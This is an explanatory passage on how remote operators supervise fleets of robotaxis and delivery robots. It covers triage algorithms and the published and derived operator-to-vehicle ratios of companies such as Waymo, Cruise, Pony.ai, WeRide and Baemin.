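An operator with a few robots can usually see which one most needs help, but this gets harder with a dozen. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) recorded which of four robots people chose to help, then trained a model to make similar choices among twelve.

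The model gives each robot a score, φ, based on its current state. It assumes that the operator chooses robot i with this probability:

P(i) = e^φ(i) / Σ e^φ(j), with the sum running over all the robots

If four robots score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the operator chooses the first 61% of the time and the second 22% of the time. The model is trained on comparisons, so it doesn't treat a robot as fine just because the operator chose another. A simpler model did treat those robots as fine. Both were tested on a simulated operator whose true preferences were known. With twelve robots to choose from, the comparison model picked the right one 79% of the time and the simpler model 32%.

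Twelve people then guided robots past hazards in a video-game environment. They scored significantly higher when the software switched them between robots than when they chose for themselves. They also felt more successful with the software, rating their success at an average of 3.92 out of 7, compared with 2.25 without it. After they saw their scores, the averages were 3.25 and 2.92, and the difference was no longer significant. The method also worked in a demonstration with three small wheeled robots, but the only operator was one of the researchers.

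The model can at best match the judgement of the person it copies. It also scores each robot separately, so its scores can't reflect that helping one stopped car would free three others behind it.

### Putting a price on an operator's time

Software can instead calculate where help would do the most good. In a 2021 study of simulated delivery robots, Dahiya and colleagues treated this as a "restless bandit" problem. Bandit problems, named after slot machines, involve dividing a limited resource among several options. They are restless if the options keep changing even when nobody chooses them, as robots do while operators are busy elsewhere.

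Finding the best policy means considering every combination of robot states. If each robot has 15 states, four robots have about 50,000 combinations and 25 robots have more than 10²⁹. Dahiya and colleagues avoided this with the Whittle index, which software can calculate for one robot at a time.

The index is based on a hypothetical penalty for using an operator's help. If the penalty is small, almost any robot is worth helping, and if it is large, only those in serious trouble are. A robot's Whittle index is the penalty at which helping it and leaving it alone are equally good. Operators go to the robots with the highest indices, as long as these are above zero. If another robot joins the fleet, the software only has to calculate that robot's index.

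With up to four robots and two operators, this method scored at most about 13% worse than the best possible policy. The score was based on how long the robots took to reach their goals, with penalties for being stuck and for using an operator. In larger simulations, with up to 25 robots, the index did better than three simpler methods. The worst of these sent operators to randomly chosen robots that were already stuck. With the index, an operator can help a robot through a difficult stretch before it gets stuck.

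But the software needed each robot's chance of failure at every point on its route, with and without help, as an input. The simulated robots also failed often. In one type of zone, a robot working alone had a 20% to 50% chance of a fault at every step. A company whose robots rarely fail would have much less data for estimating these chances.

### Robots that learn from the help they get

The methods described so far treat each request only as work to finish. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also used the human's help as training data, so that helping one robot could reduce future requests from the whole fleet. It measured "return on human effort", roughly how much the fleet achieves per unit of time people spend helping it.

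Their software gives each robot a priority score and sends available supervisors to the highest-scoring robots. In their best version, robots that have failed and can't continue come first, followed by robots whose next action is uncertain and then robots at risk of failing. But at the start of training, this version leaves failed robots idle so that supervisors can spend their time demonstrating the task. A supervisor also has to stay with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching.

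Hoque and colleagues tested this on walking and object-handling tasks with 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors. The return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the other methods, but the supervisors were also software. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the new method did only slightly better than the others. The researchers think this is partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good ways to push a block. A robot that learns from them can be unsure which way to push even when either would work, so its uncertainty doesn't mean it needs help.

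The method also assumes that supervisors are equally skilled, switch robots instantly and understand each situation perfectly. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026) drop the first assumption in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*. Their software estimates how well each operator handles each kind of failure, updates the estimate after every attempt, and accounts for urgency and current workload. In simulations and user studies, robots spent less time idle than with random assignment. Random assignment is a weak baseline, though, and a company may already match requests to certified operators, as Waymo does.

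Motional, another robotaxi company, also uses operators' answers as training data. In its letter to Markey, Motional says about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. It credits better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show how much the total fell. Waymo says its cars make materially fewer requests per mile than they used to, but gives no figures.

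### When people don't follow the ranking

An order for helping robots that is better in theory may not improve results when people have to work with it. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, tested this in the maze task in which people did best with four to six robots. With eight robots, people could have left two unused, but only three of 16 participants did something like this. Most sent too many robots into the maze and couldn't get them all out in time.

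The researchers modeled the task and used the model to search about 110 billion possible schedules, each of which ranked the kinds of help robots might need for each minute of the session. The model predicted that the best schedule would raise the average score by nearly three points, with more than one extra object collected and less than half as many robots lost.

Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three ways. In manual mode, they chose robots themselves. In guided mode, the software highlighted its recommendations, and in automatic mode, they clicked "Next" and the software chose. Scores did not differ significantly between modes (p = 0.609), and automatic mode had the lowest average. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the results showed no sign of the large gain the model had predicted.

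One reason was that people took 1.6 seconds longer per interaction in automatic mode than in manual mode. They hadn't chosen the robot, so they sometimes needed more time to work out what was happening. The delay is about 10% of the average interaction time in the earlier maze study, which was 16 seconds with eight robots. It also made the model's predictions too optimistic, because the model was based on the assumption that changing the order wouldn't affect interaction times.

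A small change in equipment also made the model's original predictions wrong. A computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15, and the researchers had to correct the model before they could test it. A robot company changes its software and maps far more than this, so it would have to keep checking its triage model against new data.

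Participants found automatic mode less demanding, but two-thirds liked it least and two-thirds liked guided mode best. Crandall and colleagues concluded that software should guide operators' attention, not dictate it. In a pilot study for *Scaled Autonomy*, by contrast, participants found highlighting confusing and preferred automatic switching. The tasks may explain the difference. In the maze, people were carrying out a plan that involved several robots, and an unexpected switch could interrupt it. In the video game, each robot had its own course, and the software had learned from the player's own choices.

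### What a wrong priority costs

In the four-robot queue, a single wrong estimate can undo the benefit of reordering. If the software estimates that A's ten-minute problem will take 30 seconds, it puts A first, and the average wait rises from 2.5 minutes to 8.5. If its estimates are correct but it has no information that A is blocking a tram, it leaves the tram stuck for six minutes.

An operator who can see the whole queue might notice such a mistake. In Crandall and colleagues' guided mode, people followed the software's recommendations about 60% of the time. In manual mode, 50% of their choices happened to match the recommendations. Some said the highlights drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. The software therefore influenced people without replacing their judgement, which limits both the harm from bad recommendations and the benefit from good ones.

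Operators in a commercial control room may have less chance to correct the order in which robots get help. At Tesla, for example, software assigns cars to operators, so a wrong priority could go uncorrected unless a supervisor steps in.

The evidence on these drawbacks is limited, because neither Crandall and colleagues nor Swamy and colleagues deliberately gave people wrong rankings. In Dunlap's experiment with simulated combat aircraft, operators who were used to good proposals also accepted bad ones, and the same could happen with rankings.

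### Summaries and drafted answers

Software can shorten each interaction instead of reordering the queue. In the running example of 20 robots and one operator, a scene summary that saved 15 seconds per request would cut the average wait from 4.2 minutes to 2.4.

In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces such summaries with a multimodal language model, which can process other kinds of data as well as text. Each car sends a compact description of the road, nearby objects and its planned path. The model describes the scene, explains and evaluates the plan, and rates the urgency of intervention from 0 to 10. A safe and efficient plan gets 0, a safe but inefficient one gets 5, and an immediate danger gets 10.

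The messages are about 40 kilobytes each, compared with 25 megabytes for raw camera images. In a laboratory test on a public 5G network, the messages arrived in 80 to 200 milliseconds, while the images took 800 to 1,000. Smaller messages could be especially useful when many cars need help at once and the network is congested.

Peng and colleagues tested the model on recorded driving scenes, some of which they paired with unsuitable plans, such as accelerating towards the car in front. The model reduced what they call the intervention failure rate by 19.9% compared with a general-purpose model that received the scenes as text. No live operators took part, so they haven't shown that the summaries save operators time.

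The model took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond. A car at 30 mph covers about 59 metres in that time, so the system is better suited to helping cars that have already stopped than to preventing crashes. The urgency score depends on what the car reports, so a car that is stopped safely might score only 5 even if an ambulance several streets away is about to need the lane it is in.

FleetAgent leaves the answer to the operator, while at the robotaxi companies Motional and May Mobility, the car's software drafts an answer first. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends the operator a proposed plan. The operator can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. May Mobility's operators can also approve or suggest driving choices that go beyond what the car may do by itself.

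Approving a good plan is probably quicker than drawing a new path, but the operator still has to look at the scene. If operators approve plans out of habit, interactions get shorter, but the company loses much of the benefit of having a person check. Simple questions, such as whether a car is empty or clean, may be better suited to full automation, because mistakes about them usually matter less than a mistake about a school bus.

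### Reducing the load

When operators are too busy, a company can also reduce the number of robots that might need them. Zoox's letter to Markey lists this as an option alongside extra operators and transfers between centres.

In the running example, withdrawing five of an operator's 25 robots nearly halves the average wait for help but reduces the number working by only about two. If a second operator were available for the remaining 20, the wait would fall to less than half a minute.

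These measures take effect at different speeds. Zoox could probably transfer sessions quickly, but this helps only if the other centre has free operators. Extra operators have to be on call. A car with passengers can't leave service until it has dropped them off, so making fewer cars available works best before the queue builds up. Waymo's fix after the San Francisco power cut acts faster, because it makes one type of request unnecessary while the cars are still on the road.

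Zoox doesn't say what level of utilisation triggers each step. Utilisation is a useful early warning, but it can't go above 100%, so it is the same whether ten cars are waiting or 300. Once every operator is busy, the length of the queue and the longest current wait are better guides to how many cars to withdraw.

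## How many robotaxis does each remote operator cover, and what do the figures count?

Published ratios for robotaxis range from 1:10 to about 1:43. Most come from investor calls in which executives didn't say which operators or cars the number covered. Waymo's published figures give anywhere from 5 to 86 cars per operator, depending on which operators and cars one counts.

### The disclosed figures

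Cruise told CNBC in November 2023 that it had used roughly one remote assistance operator for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. It had stopped its driverless service the month before.

Most of the newer ratios come from two Chinese companies listed in the United States and Hong Kong. In Pony.ai's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), technology chief Tiancheng Lou said the company was "on track to reach 1:30 by year-end". WeRide told investors that its ratio had improved from 1:10 in 2024 to 1:40 (AllMind transcript, *WRD Q4 2025 Earnings Call*). One quarter earlier, it had set a separate target for Abu Dhabi (AllMind, *Q3 2025 WeRide Inc Earnings Call*, 2025).

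The table puts these next to what Waymo, Zoox and Tesla disclosed in early 2026.

| Company | When | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | November 2023 | 1:15 to 1:20 | Remote assistance operators and driverless cars |
| WeRide | For 2024 | 1:10 | "Remote assistance" staff and vehicles, with no further definition |
| WeRide, Abu Dhabi | Q3 2025 results | 1:10 | A medium-term target for "human-to-vehicle ratio" |
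| Pony.ai | November 2025 | 1:30 | A year-end forecast for remote assistants and vehicles |
| WeRide | Q4 2025 results | 1:40 | The same measure as its 2024 figure |
| Waymo | 17 February 2026 | About 1:43 | About 70 operators on duty and a fleet of 3,000, from which the ratio follows |
| Zoox | 3 March 2026 | None | Mentions several US centres but gives no headcount |
| Tesla | 26 March 2026 | None | Names centres in Austin and Palo Alto but gives no headcount |

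Pony.ai had just over 900 robotaxis at the time of its forecast, so a 1:30 ratio would mean about 30 operators on duty if it counts the whole fleet. By 30 September 2026 the fleet had tripled to 2,768, according to the company's quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Even if the forecast was accurate, it applied to a much smaller operation.

WeRide's jump from 1:10 to 1:40 is hard to interpret. Fleet growth alone probably doesn't explain a fourfold rise, since in the queue model, going from 20 robots to 2,000 didn't quite double the ratio. The cars may need help less often, or operators may deal with each request faster. WeRide may also have changed the operators' job, for instance from watching cars to answering requests.

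The Abu Dhabi target shows how much a ratio can vary within one company. WeRide's *内幕消息截至2026年6月30日止第二季度及上半年的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports over 1,800 robotaxis worldwide at the end of July 2026, about 400 of them in the Middle East. If those 400 ran at 1:10 and the other 1,400 at 1:40, they would need 40 and 35 operators, or 1:24 for the whole company. WeRide could then accurately quote 1:10, 1:24 or 1:40, depending on which robotaxis it counted.

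### From cars owned to cars driving

Waymo's 1:43 ratio compares the operators on duty with every car it owns, including cars that are charging, being cleaned or parked overnight. The mileage Waymo published with those numbers gives a better idea of how many cars are driving.

Seventy operators on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. Each week the cars drive over 4 million miles and complete over 400,000 trips, or about 340 miles and 34 trips for each hour an operator works.

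Estimating the number of cars from the miles driven requires assuming an average speed, which includes stops at traffic lights but not time spent parked. Waymo doesn't publish this speed, so the table gives results for four assumed speeds.

| Assumed average speed | Hours each car drives per day | Cars driving at once, on average | Cars driving per operator on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 19 | 2,380 | 34 |
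| 15 mph | 13 | 1,590 | 23 |
| 20 mph | 10 | 1,190 | 17 |
| 25 mph | 8 | 950 | 14 |

The first row is unlikely because it leaves each car only five hours a day for charging, cleaning and quiet periods. At 15 mph, an operator covers an average of 23 moving cars, about half the 43 in the 1:43 ratio.

That average still combines busy hours, such as Friday evening, with quiet ones, such as four in the morning. Waymo says it has about 70 operators on duty "at any given time". If that number is constant and 50% more cars than average are driving at a busy hour, each operator has 34 moving cars at 15 mph. But Waymo plans its staffing by time of day, so it may have more operators on duty at busy hours.

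An operator may also need to help a parked or waiting car, for example by checking whether a car is clean before its next passenger or dealing with one that can't leave a pick-up point. The number of cars in service is therefore between the number driving and the number owned.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February. It had at least 3,800 cars in September 2026, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), which cites city-by-city numbers from Bloomberg. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week that month in California alone, nearly as many as it gave in all its cities in February. Dividing the September fleet by February's 70 operators would give 1:54, but this mixes figures from two dates. Waymo would need about 89 operators on duty to keep the ratio at 1:43. It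 may have hired that many, or needed fewer because its cars request help less often.

### On duty or employed

A week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers about 40 of them, so it takes at least 4.2 people to keep one seat filled all week. Waymo's 70 seats therefore need about 294 operators. If each operator misses six weeks a year for holidays, illness and training, Waymo needs about 332.

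With 294 operators employed for 3,000 cars, the ratio is about 1:10. A newspaper that counts all employed operators and a company that counts only those on duty can therefore publish ratios that differ fourfold from the same facts.

The number of people needed to staff one seat around the clock depends on shift patterns. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four a week, as Interiano describes. That averages 42 hours a week, so four people cover one seat exactly, with no allowance for breaks. May Mobility's shifts include 80 minutes of breaks and leave 6 hours 55 minutes of active work. It runs only daytime shifts, but at five shifts a week per person, covering a seat around the clock would take 4.9 people.

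The ratio also depends on whether "on duty" includes people on a break. If Waymo's 70 includes them, and Waymo's staff take breaks as often as May Mobility's operators, only about 59 are at their desks at any moment, which would make the ratio 1:51.

### Who counts as an operator

Waymo's 70 on-duty operators include the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and the police. The company doesn't give the team's size, but says that about half of its operators, including the whole team, are in the United States. If the people on duty are split the same way, the team has at most about 35 of the 70. That leaves at least about 35 operators for ordinary requests, a ratio between 1:43 and 1:86.

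The table collects the ratios that follow from Waymo's February figures. The rows with driving cars assume 15 mph.

| Operators | Cars | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 70 on duty | 3,000 owned | 1:43 |
| 70 on duty | 1,590 driving | 1:23 |
| 294 employed | 3,000 owned | 1:10 |
| 294 employed | 1,590 driving | 1:5 |
| 35 or more on duty for ordinary requests | 3,000 owned | 1:86 or lower |

Companies also differ in who talks to passengers. Waymo told California's regulator in January 2026 that a separate Rider Support team contacts passengers when the software detects that a trip has been interrupted. Tesla's remote operators can talk to passengers themselves over two-way audio, while Motional's can't see or hear inside the car. Counting everyone who responds to robotaxis or their passengers would therefore add a whole team to Waymo's 70, but might add few people at Tesla.

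A ratio can also leave out field crews. When a Motional operator can't resolve a problem remotely, the company may send someone to the car. Pony.ai's finance chief, Leo Wang, lists remote assistance and ground support as separate costs, which suggests the company's 1:30 ratio excludes the people who go out to its cars. Waymo has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call for serious incidents, and it describes them separately from its remote operators.

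Cruise shows how large the gap can be. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for every car. This figure and a ratio of one remote operator for every 15 to 20 cars can both be correct, because most of the operations workers would have had other jobs. Treating 1.5 workers per car as the operator-to-robot ratio would wrongly imply that Cruise used more people per car at any given moment than an ordinary taxi does. The remote operator ratio, however, leaves out most of the staff.

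The figures also depend on which cars are counted. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Motional's cars typically run with a person on board supervising them. That person can deal with problems that would otherwise go to a remote operator. Counting these cars therefore raises the number of cars per remote operator, but the increase is not evidence that remote operators can handle more driverless cars.

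### Requests, answers and changed plans

In Wallstreetcn's *The Other Side of Pony AI's Commercialization Push* (2026), Wang says companies should look at the scale of the service and the remote assistance ratio instead of miles per intervention. Miles per intervention is a common measure in tests with a driver on board, but Wang says it stops being relevant once there is no driver to intervene.

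The old measure loses its meaning when nobody is sitting in the car, but remote operators still intervene, and the number of cars per operator doesn't show how often. A company can also raise that number just by letting cars wait longer for help.

A company can measure how often its cars need help in at least three ways: by counting the requests the cars send, the requests operators answer, or the answers that change what a car does. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an operator answers. Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests in 1,000 miles. The cars resolve 80 themselves, operators answer the other 20, and five of those answers change a car's plan. The company could report one intervention every 10, 50 or 200 miles.

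None of these rates suits every purpose. To estimate staffing, a company needs to know how much time operators spend working, including time on requests that the car resolves while an operator is still studying the scene. The answer rate leaves that work out. The rate of changed plans understates how much the driving depends on people, because it omits approvals that the car needed. For example, a Waymo waiting for confirmation at a dark traffic light in San Francisco already had a plan to cross. An operator's approval didn't change the plan, but the car would not have moved without it.

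Some of Waymo's requests are precautions, so a company may have a high request rate because it is careful. If people counted every request as a failure, a company could most easily improve its figures by making its cars send fewer requests, whether or not they drove better.

### What Waymo's staffing reveals about its request rate

Waymo doesn't publish any of the three rates, but its other figures imply an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Each hour of operator time covers about 340 miles of driving, which leaves at most 10.6 seconds per mile. At 15 mph a mile takes four minutes, so the average car can have an operator's attention for at most 4.4% of its driving time.

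If an average answer took 30 seconds, operators could give at most one every 2.8 miles, or about 3.5 per trip. At that rate, they would have no free time and cars would wait in long queues. If operators were busy half the time, they could give one answer every 5.7 miles. They could give more answers if each took less time, but fewer for every hour the Event Response Team spends on collisions.

The true rate could be far below this ceiling, which is only the most the staff could handle, because a company that wants short waits on a bad day keeps many extra operators on hand.

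Cruise's 2023 figures can be checked more fully because the company disclosed how much of the time its cars received help, as well as the ratio of cars to operators. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, said that operators were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time, and Cruise told CNBC that a session began every four to five miles. With 15 to 20 cars each, operators would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time. At an average of 12 mph, a car takes 20 to 25 minutes to travel four to five miles, so each session would have lasted between 24 seconds and a minute. Those are plausible lengths for remote assistance sessions, so Cruise's figures are at least consistent with each other.

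The share of time that Cruise's cars were getting help is also just under Waymo's ceiling of 4.4%, so Waymo's public figures can't rule out that its cars get as much help as Cruise's did. Waymo reports that requests per mile have fallen, but it has published neither the starting rate nor the current one, so nobody outside the company can tell how far below the ceiling it is.

### California's two-minute stops

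California has tried to define one event that every robotaxi company must count. In 2024, its utilities commission adopted the term "stoppage event" for a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car "cannot proceed" without outside assistance, such as from a remote operator. Waymo counted the 1,593 stops it reported from the San Francisco power cut as stoppage events.

In comments from September 2024, before the commission adopted the definition, Waymo objected that nobody can be certain in every case that remote help was necessary unless an expert reviews each stop by hand. The objection has some force, because if a car stops behind a delivery van and an operator suggests a way around it after 125 seconds, nobody knows whether the van would have left five seconds later.

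The San Francisco count has the problem Waymo described, because it may include stops in ordinary traffic, which don't fit the definition. Another company that reviewed its stops and removed those would report fewer, even if its cars blocked the street just as often.

A definition based only on what the software logs would not require anyone to guess whether the car could have continued without help. For example, a regulator could ask for every stop in a traffic lane that lasts more than two minutes, along with how long the car had an unanswered request during that stop.

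Stoppage events are also a poor substitute for a help rate. A car that stops 50 times a day and gets an answer within 20 seconds each time has no stoppage events. If its company cuts operators and waits grow past two minutes, the same car could have dozens, although it needs as much help as before. Because the count depends on both the car and the control room, it is useful to a city that wants its streets clear, but it doesn't show whether a change came from the software or the staffing.

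Although Waymo eventually disclosed the San Francisco total, it still considers the stoppage data in its regular quarterly reports confidential.

### Seven refusals

In his letters of 3 February 2026, Markey asked directly for two of the three rates: the number of remote assistance sessions per mile or per trip, and the share of sessions in which human input altered the car's driving plan. All seven companies withheld both, and their justifications differed.

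| Company | Response on how often its vehicles get help |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Says the frequency varies and that operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | Says the rate keeps changing, isn't comparable between companies and could mislead |
| Motional | Describes the kinds of help but gives no rate and no specific reason |
| Nuro | Says details could harm security or privacy, or reveal proprietary information |
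| Tesla | Skips the question and cites trade secrets for what it left out |
| Waymo | Says the data would reveal its engineering progress and plans for growth to competitors |
| Zoox | Describes how help works but gives no rate and no specific reason |

Several companies offered to say more in private. Aurora proposed a briefing that would protect its proprietary information, and Waymo said it was willing to keep talking to Markey's office.

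Waymo was also the only company to give a number of operators. Its letter gives figures of 70 operators and 3,000 vehicles, then a few pages later lists "operator-to-vehicle ratios" among the information that is too sensitive to publish. The confidential ratios are presumably more detailed than the overall ratio these figures give, perhaps broken down by city or hour.

Markey's office responded in its report that the companies were hiding their cars' "true level of autonomy" and that lawmakers, regulators and the public need the data to understand the risks. It singled out Tesla, whose operators can drive a car themselves. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey called the companies' replies a "stunning lack of transparency", asked the federal road safety agency to investigate, and is working on legislation.

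May Mobility is right that the rates aren't comparable today. One company might count a request when the car sends it and another when an operator opens it. But this is a reason to agree on definitions, and a company worried about misleading people could publish its definition with its number. Waymo argues more convincingly that the raw number of requests isn't material to how well its software drives, because many requests are precautions that the car resolves itself. That argument doesn't cover the numbers of answers and changed plans, which Waymo also withheld.

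Markey also reads a little too much into the missing numbers. A car that often requests help but nearly always continues without an answer may be quite independent, while one that rarely does could still depend on a person in the most dangerous moments. The Austin school bus case depended on a single answer, so a request rate would not have revealed that risk, although records of wrong answers might have. Markey asked for those too, in a question about crashes and near misses involving remote assistance. Motional said it had had no such incidents, while Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential.

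### Figures that would make companies comparable

Trips per operator may be a natural basis for comparison, since most companies publish trip counts. Waymo's 400,000 trips a week come to 816 a day for each operator position. WeRide (2026) reported just over 17 daily orders per car in China in the first quarter of 2026, or about 680 per operator at a ratio of 1:40. Pony.ai reported 23 daily orders per car in Guangzhou in late 2025, or 690 per operator at 1:30. If all three ratios count cars in the same way, operators at the three companies cover broadly similar numbers of trips.

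The trips differ in length, though. Waymo's cars drive about ten miles per trip, including empty miles, which made up nearly half of its mileage in California in the third quarter of 2026. Wang told Wallstreetcn that short trips dominate Pony.ai's service in Shenzhen. Comparing by miles has the opposite problem, because cars on fast roads cover many miles in little time. Hours of driving would be a fairer measure, since an hour in traffic counts the same as an hour on a motorway.

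Four figures would answer most of the questions that a ratio leaves open.

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Operator-hours per 1,000 hours of driverless driving | How many people the service uses, whatever the size of the parked fleet |
| Requests, answers and changed plans per 1,000 hours of driving | How often cars ask, get help and act differently because of it |
| Share of operators' working time spent on requests | How much capacity is left |
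| Share of requests still open after 10 seconds and after two minutes | How often a car is left waiting |

A company would have to give the second, third and fourth figures both on average and for its busiest hour. It would also have to exclude cars with a person on board and list emergency staff separately. The last figure should include requests that the car resolved or abandoned, since these can have the longest waits.

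Waymo's public numbers work out to about 44 operator-hours per 1,000 hours of driving, assuming its cars average 15 mph. Each week, 11,760 operator-hours cover about 267,000 hours of driving.

Suppose two companies both announce a ratio of 1:40. One counts every car it owns, half of which are driving, so it uses 50 operator-hours per 1,000 hours of driving. The other counts only moving cars, so it uses 25. But in the second company's busiest hour, its operators are occupied 97% of the time and one request in eight is still open after two minutes. Passengers and other road users might reasonably prefer the first company, but they couldn't tell the two apart from the ratio alone.

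The concern about helping competitors is stronger for some of these figures than for others. Competitors could use requests per hour of driving to judge how well a company's software handles difficult streets, so a regulator might agree to publish that figure late or only as an industry total. The share of requests left open for two minutes matters most to an ambulance crew behind a stopped car, and competitors would learn much less about the software from it because a company can reduce it by hiring more operators.

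## How many delivery robots does each remote operator cover?

Pavement delivery companies say they have gone from one or more operators per robot to one operator for 20 or more robots. The table separates the ratios companies say they have achieved from those they hoped to achieve.

| Company | Date | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | July 2016 | 1:100 | Forecast |
| Starship | Early years, as described in 2022 | Two or three people per robot | Achieved |
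| Starship | September 2022 | "Tens of robots" per person | Achieved, according to the company |
| Baemin, Seoul | Launch in February 2025 | 1:2 to 1:3 | Achieved |
| Coco | 2025 | 1:10 | Goal |
| Baemin, Seoul | December 2026 | More than 1:20 | Achieved, according to the company |

### From several people per robot to many robots per person

Starship estimated that one employee would eventually operate 100 robots at a time, Fortune reported in 2016, when the company's robots had covered only about 5,000 miles in tests. According to Starship's *Robots rolling around the community* (2022), two or three people monitored every robot at first, and by September 2022 one person could oversee "tens of robots". If that means at least 20, the number of robots per person had risen at least fortyfold in a few years but was probably still well below 100.

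Starship's operators confirm robots' decisions and respond to alerts. The company's *Who we are* page describes the robots as "constantly monitored by a remote assistant", which can't mean that a person is always watching each one. Someone who watched 20 robots in turn could give each one three seconds a minute. In the Waterloo experiment, people already missed more faults with nine robots than with four.

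The ratio may also depend on where the robots work. *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* (King, 2026) reports that Starship served more than 60 university campuses until it decided to redeploy 1,200 robots to cities. Zach Rash, chief executive of the competitor Coco, argues that campuses are much easier for a robot than busy city streets. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, Starship's redeployed robots will need more help than they did on campuses.

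Coco started with people driving its robots. AutoFutures described a service with several robots per pilot, Coco's term for an operator, and no plan for full autonomy. Coco's recruitment page, *Empower cities, boost local economies, and delight customers with convenient delivery*, later listed an "increased robot-to-pilot ratio" as a goal for its engineers. In April 2025, pilots were still taking control at busy junctions and roadworks, according to *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025).

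The figure of ten robots per operator comes from Asplund's *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, an interview Rash gave five years after founding Coco in 2020. He said he could assign ten robots at a time once the software needed help much less often, so ten was a goal rather than Coco's ratio at the time. Coco has since introduced a new model, which Robotics 24/7's *Coco Robotics launches Coco 2 autonomous robots for urban deliveries* presents as a move from human-guided robots to full autonomy.

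Serve Robotics had 2,000 robots in more than 40 US cities in August 2026, according to its *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* points out that the company has published neither its operator-to-robot ratio nor how often its robots get help. Dividing the fleet by the number of operators would be misleading, because Serve told investors that its robots were used less than it expected in the second quarter.

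Serve reports that a new navigation model cut supervisors' interventions by a third and made robots more than 50% faster in difficult, crowded places (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). If that means a third fewer interventions per hour, each operator could cover one and a half times as many robots. If it means a third fewer per mile, a robot going 50% faster would need help as often per hour as before, so each operator could cover more deliveries but no more robots.

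### What Baemin's 1:20 counts

Baemin's ratio is the easiest to examine because Woowa Brothers, which runs the service, published other figures with it. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, writes that one operator "can" oversee more than 20 robots, while Edaily's *배민 로봇 딜리 상용화 2년, 배달 거리 늘고 시간 줄었다* (2026) reports that each controller is responsible for that many. The service started with four robots and now has more than 20, according to Lee, so one operator could cover roughly the entire fleet.

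Few of those robots are moving at any moment. Together they drive just over 7,000 km a month autonomously, and the service runs 14 hours a day, so they cover about 17 km per hour of service over a 30-day month. If a robot on a trip averages 5 km/h, including stops, then on average only three or four of the operator's 20 robots are on the move at once. The others must be loading, charging or waiting for orders, though more will be out at busy times.

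Baemin's robots complete 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, but this figure is a poor measure of the operator's workload. The remaining 0.8% is about 56 km a month, which an operator could drive in 11 hours at 5 km/h, less than 3% of the 420 hours of service. That estimate leaves out time when the robot is stationary, such as while it waits at a kerb for someone to check the traffic or while an operator works out why its wheel is stuck.

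Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level, a change similar in size to the rise from two or three robots per operator to 20. However, this may not explain the whole rise, because each robot also does far more work than it did at launch. The first four robots drove a total of 56 km a month autonomously, or 14 km each, compared with up to 350 km each now. Trips have become only 17% longer since March 2025, so most of that increase comes from extra deliveries. On these figures, each robot would need help more than twice as often per month as it did at launch. The true increase is smaller, because the 56 km excludes any distance that people drove the robots.

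A change in the operators' job probably did more to raise the ratio. At first they had to watch every robot continuously. Now the company's system assigns them a task only when a robot needs help, which is also how Waymo's operators work.

A fleet of about 20 robots can't show whether 1:20 would hold in a much larger one. In *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026), Kim Byung-oh, who runs Woowa's robotics laboratory, says he expects the service to be profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide. At 1:20, a fleet of that size would need 100 to 150 operators on duty. Pooling might allow more robots per operator by then, unless the robots in new districts need more help than those in Gangnam.

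### A robot can wait longer than its cargo

A stopped delivery robot is usually much less dangerous than a stopped robotaxi. *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026) reports that Baemin's latest model weighs under 100 kg and has a top speed of 15 km/h. At that speed it has less than 1/200 of the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 50 km/h. It can also stop almost anywhere on a wide pavement without blocking traffic, so a wait of a minute or two often does little harm.

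Delays matter more for hot food. Rash told Asplund that Coco has a window of 15 or 20 minutes for each delivery. If an operator has ten robots and one stall adds five minutes to the other orders, he said, the service is "not usable". In a made-up example from his colleague Daniel Singer, a company earns $1 on each of 100 orders and loses all of that profit by refunding two orders at $50 each. Higher ratios reduce labour costs, but refunds for a few more late orders could cancel the saving.

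Pooling makes this kind of delay less likely, and Coco's software already moves pilots between orders and countries. Sharing pilots across countries is especially useful for food delivery, where demand peaks at mealtimes. Coco operates in Los Angeles and Helsinki, which are ten hours apart for most of the year, so a pilot could help with dinner in one city and breakfast in the other.

### How road crossings limit the ratio

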